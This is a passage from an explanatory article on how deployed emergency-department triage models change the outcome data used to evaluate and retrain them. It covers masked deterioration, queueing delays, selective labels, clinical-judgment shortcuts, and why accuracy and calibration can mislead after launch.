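# Retraining and evaluating a triage model on data it has changed

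## What a triage model is and why its data change

A triage model is a statistical or machine-learning model whose score decides the order in which patients or cases get attention. Emergency departments are the usual setting, because they can rarely see everyone at once and some patients cannot safely wait. Triage scoring is older than machine learning. Medical experts drew up the Manchester Triage System, which came into use throughout Europe, to shorten the wait of urgent patients. According to *Prognosis Research Strategy (PROGRESS) 3*, a 2013 guide to medical risk models, they did so without statistical modelling of patient data. Newer models take their weights from records of past visits. Once such a model is in use, new records depend on it, because its scores change who gets early care and early care changes what happens to patients. Those outcomes are then used to check the model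 and build the next one.

### One emergency department

For example, in an emergency department with a full waiting room, a nurse enters each new patient's age, vital signs and complaint into a triage model. The model estimates the patient's risk of deterioration, which here means death in hospital or admission to intensive care. Staff see the patients with the highest estimated risk first. The hospital records which patients deteriorated, and a year later its analysts refit the model to those records.

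The label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict and that analysts later use to evaluate it. It is 1 for a patient who deteriorated and 0 for one who did not. Training means fitting the model to labelled past visits, say 20,000 of them, and retraining means fitting it again, perhaps to the next year's 20,000. A ranking orders patients by score, so a patient with a risk of 35% goes ahead of one with a risk of 12%. A threshold turns the score into an action. If the threshold is 20%, the first patient gets priority and the second waits. A flagged patient is one whom the model moves ahead of others.

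*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, 2026) describes a system of this kind in use at three emergency departments of one American health system. It uses age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, chief complaint and active medical problems to estimate three risks: critical care (the same outcome as in the example above), emergency surgery and hospital admission. If the probability of critical care or emergency surgery is high enough, the system recommends level 1 or 2, the most urgent. It sorts everyone else into levels 3 to 5 by their probability of admission. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds and may choose a different level. The final level guides the rest of the visit. Patients at the most urgent levels are evaluated immediately, many at the least urgent levels go to a fast track, and those in the middle wait longer.

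After the tool arrived, the share of visits at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes. The study attributes 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other differences. Some of its authors work for the vendor, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out every other cause. Still, so large a change in the levels means many patients took a different path through the department.

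Giving one patient priority delays others. Johansson, Fodor and colleagues (2026), in *Triage effectiveness*, used 463,209 visits to eight Swedish emergency departments, where nurses assign the priority levels, to measure how triage changes the queue compared with first come, first served. In one of their worked examples, a time-critical patient joins the queue tenth but sees a doctor fifteenth, which is worse than having no triage. They also found that the order in which doctors saw patients differed greatly from the order the priorities implied. Staff evidently reorder the queue after triage, so a score influences a patient's wait but doesn't fully determine it.

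A rain forecast does not affect whether it rains, so a forecaster who announced a 30% chance of rain on 100 different days can check those forecasts by counting the wet days. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, borrow a distinction from Yuval Noah Harari's book *Sapiens*. Outcomes do not depend on predictions in a level-one system, such as the weather, but they do in a level-two system, such as the oil market, where news of a forecast price rise sets off buying that pushes the price past the forecast. They argue that intensive care models belong mostly to level two because their purpose is to change what happens to patients. Triage models have the same purpose.

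### Measures of accuracy

Before launch, the department's analysts test the model on 1,000 old visits, using the 20% threshold. The model did not learn from these visits and could not have influenced them.

| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above threshold | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Score below threshold | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome who score above the threshold, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome who score below the threshold, 810 of 900, or 90%. The positive predictive value is the share of patients above the threshold who deteriorated, 60 of 150, or 40%. The negative predictive value is the share of patients below the threshold who stayed well, 810 of 850, or about 95%.

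Moving the threshold to reduce missed critical illnesses increases false alarms, and vice versa. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, project that machine-learning triage could mean 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits, but 45 to 120 more false alarms. Those figures come from a scenario model with assumed thresholds and disease rates, and no hospital has observed them.

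Two other measures, the AUROC and calibration, do not require a threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called the c-statistic) is the probability that a random patient with the outcome scores higher than a random patient without it. A model with an AUROC of 0.9 ranks nine out of ten such pairs correctly, while 0.5 is no better than chance. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. For example, if 200 patients each receive a predicted risk of 10%, about 20 of them should deteriorate.

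A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated, because the AUROC depends only on order. Halving every predicted risk would leave the AUROC unchanged but ruin the calibration. Calibration matters wherever a risk threshold triggers an action. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a doctor who suggests a biopsy when the risk of high-grade prostate cancer reaches 10%. A model that overestimates risk will lead to many unnecessary biopsies, however well it ranks patients.

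Triage models do well as measured by AUROC. Ashour and El-Banna pooled four studies of adult emergency patients and found an AUROC of 0.874 for predicting critical care or deterioration. They add that such a figure does not show that patients fare better.

### Two possible outcomes and one record

After launch, comparing scores with outcomes no longer has a simple meaning, and some notation helps show why. Each patient has two possible outcomes. Y(early) is 1 if the patient would deteriorate when staff see them early and 0 if not, and Y(late) is defined the same way for the case where they wait. The hospital sees only one of the two. For a patient seen early, the record contains Y(early), and Y(late) is the counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened if the patient had waited. "Early" and "late" are simplifications, because waits are measured in minutes and what early care involves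 may depend on who else is in the queue.

Many patients will deteriorate, or stay well, no matter when the doctor sees them, so their labels do not depend on their place in the queue. The model distorts the labels of patients whose outcome depends on when they are seen, chiefly those who deteriorate if seen late but not if seen early (Y(late) = 1 and Y(early) = 0). If the model flags such a patient, early care prevents the deterioration, and the record shows someone who stayed well and looks low-risk. This is masked deterioration. If the model ranks the same patient low, the wait leads to a deterioration, which the record shows. This is caused deterioration. The department wanted a model for these patients in particular, so the distortion is worst where the model is most useful.

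Suppose that among 100 feverish patients with low blood pressure, 30 would deteriorate if they waited and 10 if staff saw them early. In the old records such patients mostly waited, so the first model estimates their risk at close to 30% and flags them. Staff then see them early, and the new records show 10 deteriorations. Naive retraining fits a new model to these records without correcting for the old model's effect. The new model estimates a risk of 10%, which is below the 20% threshold, so the group loses its priority. Both sets of records are accurate, but the old ones describe Y(late) and the new ones Y(early), and the label column doesn't show this difference.

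Deterioration that the model causes has the opposite effect. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that predicts 9% survival for stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure. The hospital withholds ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, from anyone whose predicted survival is below 10%. The patients die without it, and the refitted model predicts 0% survival for this group.

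Confounding makes it hard to fix this by comparing recorded patients who went in early with those who waited. Confounding is distortion that arises when what drives the treatment decision also affects the outcome. Nurses send the sickest patients in early, so the early group may deteriorate more often than the late group even if early care helps everyone in it.

### Drift and the model's own effect

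Records also change for reasons unrelated to the model, as the population ages, treatments improve, and hospitals replace their record systems. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, use the term "dataset shift" for such changes over time in practice, patients and information systems. The everyday word is "drift".

EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, is a well-documented case. Van Calster and colleagues report its record on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Better care is one likely reason, and it may also have made surgeons more willing to operate on riskier patients. The AUROC showed no systematic decline. Jenkins,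 Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, point out that a successor model did not appear until about 13 years after the original.

The model's own effect is the part of the change that would not have happened if the hospital had never used the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) calls this an endogenous shift, and calls change from other causes an exogenous shift. An ageing population causes an exogenous shift. A triage system causes an endogenous shift if it alters which patients turn up, as does a readmission model that prompts a follow-up visit and so prevents the readmission.

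Sometimes the cause of a change is clear. Davis and colleagues tracked a suicide risk model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center by the number of patients staff must screen to find one true case (1 divided by the positive predictive value). The monthly median rose from 19 to 136 in February 2021 because the hospital had started using the model on a much broader population. The median stayed near 22 among the original kind of patient.

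The cause is often unclear. A second Vanderbilt model, which predicts readmission, seemed to overpredict readmissions in its last year of monitoring. Davis and colleagues note that this could mean better care or worsening calibration. EuroSCORE's predicted risk was well above observed risk, and a successful triage model produces the same pattern when flagged patients get early care and stay well.

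The two cases call for different responses, though. If patients' underlying risk has really fallen, refitting to recent data brings the model up to date. If the fall consists of masked deterioration, refitting removes the signal that protected patients. Anyone who evaluates or retrains a triage model therefore has to work out what they can learn about risk from records that the model's own scores helped to shape.

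### Where the idea and its name come from

*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it described and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true. If the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, without jumps, at least one forecast equals the outcome it brings about.

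The best-known warning in medicine is a 2019 article by Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*. It describes how a model in use changes decisions, which change outcomes, so that the associations the model learned stop holding. Lenert and colleagues wanted to model the treatments directly. In a reply the same year, *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims*, Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues agreed about the problem but thought this solution insufficient without an explicitly counterfactual question about what the patient's risk is if nobody intervenes. They warned that a model built without this question will class high-risk patients as low-risk, because treatment lowered the risk of similar patients in the past.

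The general name for this effect is performative prediction, a machine learning term for prediction in which deploying a model changes the data it will later be tested or trained on. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021; first released in 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. Its example is a bank that charges a borrower a high interest rate because it expects a default, and so makes default more likely. The adjective comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance such as "I promise" carries out an act instead of describing one (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*).

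Perdomo and colleagues leave ordinary drift out of their framework. They assume that the deployed model alone determines the distribution of patients and outcomes, so deploying the same model at two different times produces the same distribution. This assumption lets them work out where repeated retraining leads. No hospital satisfies it exactly, because patients and treatments keep changing while the model is in use.

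## Tracing how a priority score reaches the recorded outcome

Several mechanisms can produce the same fall in recorded risk, and it is impossible to distinguish between them from outcome data alone. The first task is therefore to draw every route from the score to the label, before anyone fits or tests a model. This drawing, called a causal diagram, has the score on the left, the label on the right, and between them everything that staff do differently because of the score: whom they see first, which tests they order, whom they treat, and whom they transfer or send home. An arrow runs from one item to another when changing the first would change the second. Nurses and doctors have to help draw the diagram, because many of the arrows represent habits that no database records.

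A priority score can change the recorded outcome by affecting the patient's health or by affecting only how that health is recorded.

### Routes through the patient's health

The department wants a high score to lead to early care that prevents a deterioration. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that forecasts a dangerous drop in blood pressure within six hours among ward patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When clinicians respond to a high score with fluids and hydrocortisone and the blood pressure holds, the records show a high score, prompt treatment and a good outcome. The records look the same after a false alarm if staff treated that patient too. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often clinicians act on the score. If they nearly always do, a model that seems inaccurate may be prompting treatment that prevents the drops it predicts.

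A patient who deteriorates because of a longer wait is recorded as someone the model missed, just like a patient who would have deteriorated anyway. The times of arrival and first contact with a doctor give some indication of which happened, but a long wait doesn't prove that waiting caused the deterioration.

Suppose a department treats 1,000 patients each quarter, and the model flags 200 of them because they show a warning sign. The table compares a quarter in which staff see patients in order of arrival with one in which they see flagged patients first.

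| | Patients | Deteriorations, order of arrival | Deteriorations, with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | 200 | 60 (30%) | 24 (12%) |
| No warning sign | 800 | 40 (5%) | 56 (7%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 80 (8%) |

On balance, 20 fewer patients deteriorate with the model. There are 36 masked deteriorations among the 200 flagged patients and 16 caused deteriorations among the other 800, who now wait longer. These would be net figures if early care harmed a few patients or waiting helped a few. Once the model is in use, the hospital sees only the last column. Of the 176 flagged patients who stayed well, 140 would have stayed well anyway, and their outcomes look the same as those of the 36 whom early care protected. Likewise, nobody can tell which 16 of the 56 unflagged patients who deteriorated did so because they waited longer.

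The warning sign's risk ratio, the risk with the sign divided by the risk without it, falls from 30% / 5% = 6 to 12% / 7%, or about 1.7. Masking alone would have lowered it to 2.4, and the longer waits alone to 4.3. Naive retraining would therefore give the sign far less weight.

Some scores lead staff to do less for the patients at highest risk. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a model that estimates the chance of death. A very high estimate can lead a clinical team to replace life-saving treatment with supportive care. The patient then dies, and the forecast looks accurate in the records. Evaluators can check for this by looking for a kind of patient whom nobody treats any more. In their example of transplant patients denied ECMO, Balcarcel and colleagues note that the technology might improve without the hospital noticing, because nobody in that group would receive it. A single risk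 threshold also treats all high-risk patients alike, although Balcarcel and colleagues point out that ECMO can be futile for one, such as someone with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a heart transplant, and might benefit another.

### Routes that change only the record

Many labels exist only if someone ordered a test. For example, a department needs a blood test to confirm a heart attack. If staff order this test mainly for flagged patients, most of the heart attacks they find will be in that group. Milder cases among other patients go unrecorded, so the score seems to have picked out the right people. Outcomes recorded only for patients selected by an earlier decision are called selective labels. A jump in the testing rate at the score's threshold is a sign of this problem, but it's easy to miss if the database stores "no test" as "no disease".

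Treatment can also end the hospital's monitoring for the outcome. A patient who receives a transplant leaves the waiting list, so nobody learns whether they would have died waiting. A flagged emergency patient may go straight to another hospital for surgery. In both cases the record stops early and shows no deterioration. An analyst who counts every such record as a 0 makes the treated patients, who are often the sickest, look safe. Shorter follow-up for flagged patients than for others is a warning sign of this problem.

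A label may record a staff action. Deterioration partly does, because a doctor decides whether to admit a patient to intensive care. Rizer, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Early clinical deterioration among emergency department boarders*, studied 173,168 American patients waiting in emergency departments for a hospital bed. They counted a patient as deteriorating if staff moved them up to intermediate or intensive care within 48 hours of the admission order, which happened to 3.6%. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, give two more examples, the time of the first antibiotic and the complication grades that doctors assign on fixed dates.

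Such labels are reasonable for forecasting what staff will do, for instance to plan beds. They are weaker as measures of health, because the score itself can cause the recorded event. Suppose doctors respond to the flag by admitting 10 stable patients from the 200 to intensive care as a precaution. The records would show 34 deteriorations instead of 24, although none of those 10 got worse. This raises the recorded risk of flagged patients while masking lowers it, so two large distortions can offset each other and produce a figure that looks normal. Admissions soon after a high score, without any change in vital signs, suggest that the score is causing them.

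### Why one patient's priority is another's delay

The 16 caused deteriorations come from the queue. A doctor sees one patient at a time, so moving someone forward ten places moves ten people back by one. Queueing theory gives the size of the effect. Let S be the average time a doctor spends on a patient, ρ the share of the doctor's time that is occupied, and ρ₁ the share that flagged patients occupy. The average waits are:

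- for everyone, in order of arrival: ρS / (1 − ρ)
- for flagged patients, when they go first: ρS / (1 − ρ₁)
- for everyone else, when flagged patients go first: ρS / ((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ))

These are the simplest case of the formulas in Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*. They hold when a single doctor finishes with each patient before starting the next, patients arrive at random, and treatment times follow the same exponential distribution in both groups.

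Take a doctor who spends 10 minutes on each patient and is busy 80% of the time. In order of arrival, patients wait 40 minutes on average. If the model flags a fifth of them and they go first, they wait 9.5 minutes and the others wait 47.6. Each flagged patient saves about 30 minutes and each of the others loses about 8. There are four times as many of the others, so the total time lost equals the total time saved. Reordering only redistributes the waiting. (A fast track is different, because it gives some patients their own staff.)

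The delay to the other patients depends on how crowded the department is. Each waits about 1 minute longer if the doctor is busy half the time and about 20 minutes longer if the doctor is busy 90% of the time. Labels from a crowded winter may therefore include more deterioration caused by the added wait than labels from a quiet summer, even with the same model.

Radiology departments face the same trade-off with AI triage devices, which check each scan for one condition and move suspicious scans up the radiologist's list. Thompson, Levine and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) modelled one such device in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* (2024). They assumed a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 89%, the averages for 82 FDA-cleared devices. In their main case, 10% of patients have the disease, and a single radiologist takes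 10 minutes per scan, is busy 80% of the time and breaks off at once to read a flagged scan. The radiologist then gets to patients with the disease about 36 minutes sooner on average. The saving shrinks to a few minutes if the radiologist is busy only 30% of the time.

Patients whose disease the device misses are worse off than without it, because they join the slow queue. With these settings, they wait about 49 minutes on average, compared with 40 minutes when patients are taken in order of arrival.

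Patients whose disease no device is designed to detect also face delays. Mastrianni and colleagues, also at the FDA, simulated a department that reads brain scans for three kinds of stroke. It has one device for blocked large arteries and another for subdural haemorrhage (bleeding beneath the brain's outer lining), but none for subarachnoid haemorrhage, another urgent kind of bleed. Patients with blocked arteries or subdural bleeds had their scans read sooner, while those with subarachnoid bleeds waited significantly longer. When the researchers made the subdural device flag more scans, it mistakenly flagged some subarachnoid bleeds and moved them up the queue. Eventually, patients with subarachnoid bleeds waited less time than they would have without the devices.

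An evaluation of each device on its own target disease would have shown only benefits. These results come from a simulation. Mastrianni and colleagues had no hospital data on several devices working at once, although real data supported the earlier one-device version.

### Evidence that waiting harms patients

Longer waits distort the labels only if waiting harms people. Any harm is hard to measure because staff decide who waits. Asheim, Nilsen and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of emergency department delays on 30-day mortality in Central Norway*, analysed 165,183 arrivals at one hospital from 2011 to 2018. About 6% of the patients who left the department within an hour died within 30 days, against 3.4% overall, and the risk fell as stays got longer. Confounding is the likely reason, since staff hurry the sickest patients through.

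To get round this, Asheim and colleagues looked for an instrumental variable, in this case something that lengthens a patient's stay but is unrelated to that patient's condition. They used how long other patients had waited for triage shortly before the patient arrived, and how many of them nurses had put in the most urgent category. Each of those top-priority patients added 5.6 minutes to the stay of later arrivals, so the trade-off in the queueing formulas also occurs in a real department.

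An extra hour in the department changed the 30-day risk of death by an estimated 0.01 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.51 to 0.54). That is close to no effect, but the interval includes an increase of half a percentage point per hour, which would be large against a base risk of 3.4%. The setting is also unusual, because general practitioners see most patients first and some of the most urgent cases bypass the department.

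Much larger English studies do find an association. The Office for National Statistics' *Association between time spent in emergency care and 30-day post-discharge mortality, England* (2025) covers 6.7 million people who attended a major emergency department in 2021–22, excluding those who needed immediate resuscitation. The analysis adjusts for age, complaint, existing illnesses and social circumstances. Compared with patients who spent two hours in the department, the odds of dying within 30 days of leaving it were 1.1 times as high after three hours, 1.6 times after six and 2.1 times after twelve. The office says it cannot be certain the delay caused the deaths. It had no data on overcrowding, and some patients stay longer because they need a specialist.

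Jones, Moulton and colleagues (2022), in *Association between delays to patient admission from the emergency department*, studied only patients admitted to English hospitals between 2016 and 2018. *Corridor care and boarding harm* (2026), an overview on the emergency medicine blog St Emlyn's, puts their number at 5.2 million. Mortality began to rise five hours after arrival, and there was one extra death for every 72 patients who waited 8 to 12 hours. The same overview reports that Howlett, Cameron and Wood, in *Medical patient boarding in the emergency department as a source of crowding*, found 8.4% higher odds of death within 30 days for every additional four hours patients waited for a bed. Their data run from 2023 to 2025. Both studies are observational, so how long the sickest patients waited could still distort the figures.

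The best evidence that shorter waits reduce mortality comes from England's target of treating emergency patients within four hours. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) found that the target cut the affected waits by 21 minutes and that mortality fell by 14%. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them, which could explain part of the fall, but the economists' analysis of patient severity and crowding suggests that the shorter waits were the cause.

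The effect of a wait also depends on who is waiting. In *Just a Minute*, Woodworth and Holmes compared similar patients who waited for different lengths of time because some triage nurses are stricter than others. An extra hour's wait raised the cost of care by about 30% for patients with the most acute conditions, and the effect shrank to zero among less urgent patients. Cost is only a rough proxy for health, but the pattern suggests that a model does the most damage when it wrongly ranks urgent patients low and delays their care.

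The length of the delay also seems to matter. The meta-analysis *Emergency Department Boarding and Mortality* (2026) found no significant rise in hospital deaths among patients who waited up to six hours for a bed, but higher mortality after longer waits. Small studies can miss an effect. In *Day of Arrival as a Determinant of Endoscopy Timing* (2026), the weekday schedule largely determined how long patients with internal bleeding waited for an endoscopy. The study detected no difference in mortality, but only 22 patients died, and the odds ratio for death after waiting more than 24 hours could be anywhere from 0.50 to 4.03.

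On this evidence, long delays probably harm some patients. But most of the evidence concerns stays of many hours, often including the wait for a bed, while a triage model mainly changes the wait for a doctor. Among the 800 unflagged patients in the running example, risk rises from 5% to 7%, an odds ratio of 1.4. That ratio is between the Office for National Statistics' figures for three and six hours, so the example fits a department where the model adds hours to some waits. Where the model adds ten minutes, deterioration caused by the delay is likely to be much rarer.

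### Clinical judgment in the model's inputs

Staff also influence the model's inputs. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood test for lactate. A model that scores the patient later can use the order itself, even before the result comes back. It may then predict sepsis well because a doctor already suspects it. Yang and colleagues call this a predictive shortcut. Unplanned scans, requests for a specialist and more frequent observations can also indicate what staff suspect.

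They distinguish the shortcut from data leakage, in which a model uses information that wasn't available when it made the prediction, such as a discharge code. The lactate order was already in the system, so a check for leakage wouldn't flag it. The shortcut fails when a hospital wants the model to warn staff about patients nobody is worried about yet, because nobody has ordered a lactate test for those patients.

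Yang and colleagues cite an analysis of about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models using only administrative data and care team activity, without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, performed nearly as well as published models that used the full record. They also cite an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial product. Its AUROC was 0.62 when researchers counted every prediction made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they excluded predictions made after the first evidence that staff were planning treatment, the AUROC fell to 0.47, no better than chance.

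An updated version did much better. Its AUROC was 0.82–0.92, and it fell only to 0.80–0.90 when the evaluation stopped at the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Hospitals therefore have to measure how much their own model depends on clinical judgment. The drop in AUROC is an imperfect measure of this, because leaving out later predictions also changes which patients remain and how many of them have the outcome.

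Removing orders from the inputs doesn't solve the problem, because a worried nurse also takes a patient's blood pressure more often. A model that updates its score throughout the stay is heavily exposed to this problem, while one that scores patients only on arrival, from their age, vital signs and complaint, has little exposure to it.

Retraining can turn the shortcut into a feedback loop. If a flag prompts a doctor to order a lactate test, the order enters the next training set, and the new model learns partly from the old model's flags. Patients can also affect the model's inputs. Fybish and Susnjak point out that someone who knows high-risk patients get extra care might exaggerate their symptoms.

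### Questions to ask of any system

Answering the following questions will reveal most of the routes in a particular hospital. Staff can answer some of them, and others need a database query.

- What do staff do differently when the score is high, and how often do they actually do it?
- Who waits longer as a result, and by how much on the busiest days?
- Does any score lead staff to withhold a treatment, and is there a kind of patient who no longer receives it at all?
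- Does the label depend on a test? If so, who orders it, and how does the database store a missing result?
- How long does the hospital follow each patient, and does treatment or transfer cut this short?
- Is any part of the label a staff decision, and can staff see the score when they make it?
- Which inputs exist only because someone was already worried, and will they exist at the moment when the hospital needs the prediction?
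- Which version of the model scored each patient in the data, and did staff see the score before they acted? Without this information, an analyst cannot separate records that the model influenced from records that it didn't.

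## Checking the accuracy of a deployed model

The department's analysts now check the model against the quarter in which staff used it. The model flagged 200 patients, of whom 24 deteriorated, a positive predictive value of 12%. In total, 80 patients deteriorated that quarter, so the model's sensitivity was 30%. For comparison, the analysts apply the model retrospectively to the quarter in which staff saw patients in order of arrival, because the model could not have affected those patients.

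| | Order of arrival | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorations per 1,000 patients | 100 | 80 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 12% |
| Specificity | 84% | 81% |
| Negative predictive value | 95% | 93% |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.55 |

Every measure of accuracy is worse after launch. The AUROC, which here treats the flag as a score with only two values, has fallen to 0.55, barely better than chance. But the model flags the same kind of patient as before, and deteriorations have fallen by a fifth. An analyst who saw only the accuracy figures might recommend switching the model off, which would bring back 20 deteriorations a quarter.

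Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* that alerts at Stanford Hospital cut emergency escalations by 10.4 percentage points among patients right at the alert threshold. In a later accuracy check, each alert that prevented an escalation would count as a false alarm.

### When patients do worse and accuracy holds up

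Accuracy can also improve because a model does harm. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this happens in a deliberately simple setting. There is one treatment, which a patient either gets or doesn't, one yes-or-no outcome, and one yes-or-no feature that divides patients into two groups. They make three assumptions:

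- Before launch, doctors treated everyone or treated no one.
- After launch, they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, and this separates the two groups.
- The proportion of patients in each group stays the same.

Here, a model is called harmful if it worsens a group's outcomes, and self-fulfilling if its AUROC after deployment is at least as high as before.

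In one example, a cancer centre wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped.

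Suppose the centre has 50 patients with slow-growing tumours and 50 with fast-growing tumours. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with it and 20% without it. When the centre treated everyone, 30 patients with slow-growing tumours and 20 with fast-growing tumours survived, and the model's AUROC was 0.60. Under the new policy, patients with fast-growing tumours do not receive radiotherapy, and only 10 survive. The AUROC rises to 0.71 because the model already predicted worse survival for these patients, and withholding radiotherapy lowers their survival further.

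The proof has three steps. First, doctors used to treat both groups alike and now treat them differently, so only one group's care has changed. The other group's outcomes stay as they were. Second, when a score has only two values, its AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which depends only on the size of each group and how often the outcome occurs in it. The relationship can be written as

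AUROC = ½ + ½ × q(1 − q)(h − l) / (r(1 − r))

where h and l are the outcome rates in the high-scoring and low-scoring groups, q is the share of patients in the high-scoring group, and r is the overall rate. Third, van Amsterdam and colleagues show in the 2023 preprint of their article that if only h changes, the AUROC moves in the same direction as h, and if only l changes, it moves in the opposite direction. An analyst who knows which group's care changed can therefore tell from the AUROC whether that group's outcome became more or less common.

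Whether that was good or bad depends on what the model predicts and what doctors did before:

| Predicted outcome | Who gets treatment after launch | Earlier practice | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, such as deterioration | Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
| Bad, such as deterioration | Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
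| Good, such as survival | Patients with the best prospects | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Good, such as survival | Patients with the best prospects | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |

If a treatment helps both low-risk and high-risk patients, giving it only to those with the best prospects always raises the model's AUROC. This policy is harmful if everyone used to get the treatment and beneficial if no one did. Giving the same treatment only to high-risk patients always lowers the AUROC of a model that predicts a bad outcome. These effects occur however accurate the model was on old data, so even an excellent validation before launch cannot rule out harm.

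Van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated the change in AUROC for many combinations of group size, baseline risk and treatment effect. Harmful models kept or improved their AUROC even with moderate treatment effects, and also when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups. In some settings the AUROC rose by more than 0.1.

Doctors sometimes reserve treatment for patients with good prospects. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer (unrelated to the Manchester Triage System) is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*, the surgeon Ewen Harrison imagines a hospital that predicts recovery after knee replacement. It plans to use the predictions to find patients who need intensive rehabilitation, but therapists are scarce, so it gives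 the sessions to those with the best predicted recovery. The others recover slowly, as predicted, partly because they got less physiotherapy.

The first step of the proof doesn't hold for a triage queue, because the queue changes care for both groups. Flagged patients get care sooner, as in the first row of the table, where a fall in the AUROC means benefit. Everyone else waits longer, which resembles the second row, where a fall means harm. Both effects lower the AUROC, so its fall doesn't show which is larger.

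Suppose the added waiting in the running example had caused 40 deteriorations instead of 16. The total would be 104, more than there would be with no model. The positive predictive value would still be 12%, while sensitivity would fall from 30% to 23% and the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.52. An analyst looking at these metrics could easily mistake one situation for the other.

### Calibration before and after launch

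Calibration leads to a stronger result. Suppose a model fits the old records perfectly, so that its prediction for each group equals that group's observed risk. It stays calibrated after launch only if those risks stay the same. For each group,

new risk − old risk = (new share treated − old share treated) × (risk if treated − risk if untreated)

The right-hand side is zero only if the group's treatment did not change or the treatment does not affect the group's risk. So a model that is calibrated both before and after launch has not changed the outcome in either group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions.

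In the running example, a model calibrated on the old records predicts 30% for flagged patients and 5% for the rest. The observed rates after launch are 12% and 7%, so the model seems to overestimate the risk for flagged patients and underestimate it for the rest. Both errors occur because launching the model changed which patients wait.

The theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts, so "not useful" is too strong in one respect. If a cancer centre stopped giving radiotherapy to patients whose survival it doesn't affect, the survival model would stay calibrated, and those patients would avoid the side effects.

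The proof also assumes that each group has its own score. Real models give the same score to very different patients, and opposite effects can then cancel out. Suppose 100 patients with sepsis and 100 with heart failure all have a predicted 30% risk of deterioration, and staff respond to the score by giving intravenous fluids. If the fluids prevent ten deteriorations in the first group and cause ten in the second, 60 of the 200 still deteriorate. The model looks calibrated at that score, although it has changed the outcomes of 20 patients. Checking calibration separately by diagnosis would reveal both effects.

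Good calibration on old records doesn't show whether treatment works. *2-Step Agent* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which higher outcomes are better. A patient's own characteristics contribute 1 to the outcome, each unit of treatment adds 1, and past patients received one unit on average, so a perfectly calibrated model predicts 2. The decision maker initially expects treatment to help, but wrongly believes that past patients received an average of minus one unit (doses are relative to a reference level). Given that belief, a prediction of 2 makes sense only if treatment lowers the outcome, so the decision maker withholds it and the patient does worse. A decision maker who knew the true average dose would have made the right choice from the same prediction.

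### Care withheld because of a poor prognosis

Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical intensive care example in which a hospital withholds ECMO from transplant patients with a predicted survival of 9%. The example shows how a harmful policy can come to look well calibrated. The first model guides care from 2020 to 2025, and the refitted model guides it from 2025 to 2030.

Suppose 100 such patients arrive in each period. About nine would have survived under the old practice, but none do now. In a 2025 check, the first model correctly ranks these patients as the most likely to die. If other patients' outcomes haven't changed, its AUROC has gone up. Its calibration is off by nine percentage points, which makes it look slightly too optimistic, so refitting seems a sensible remedy.

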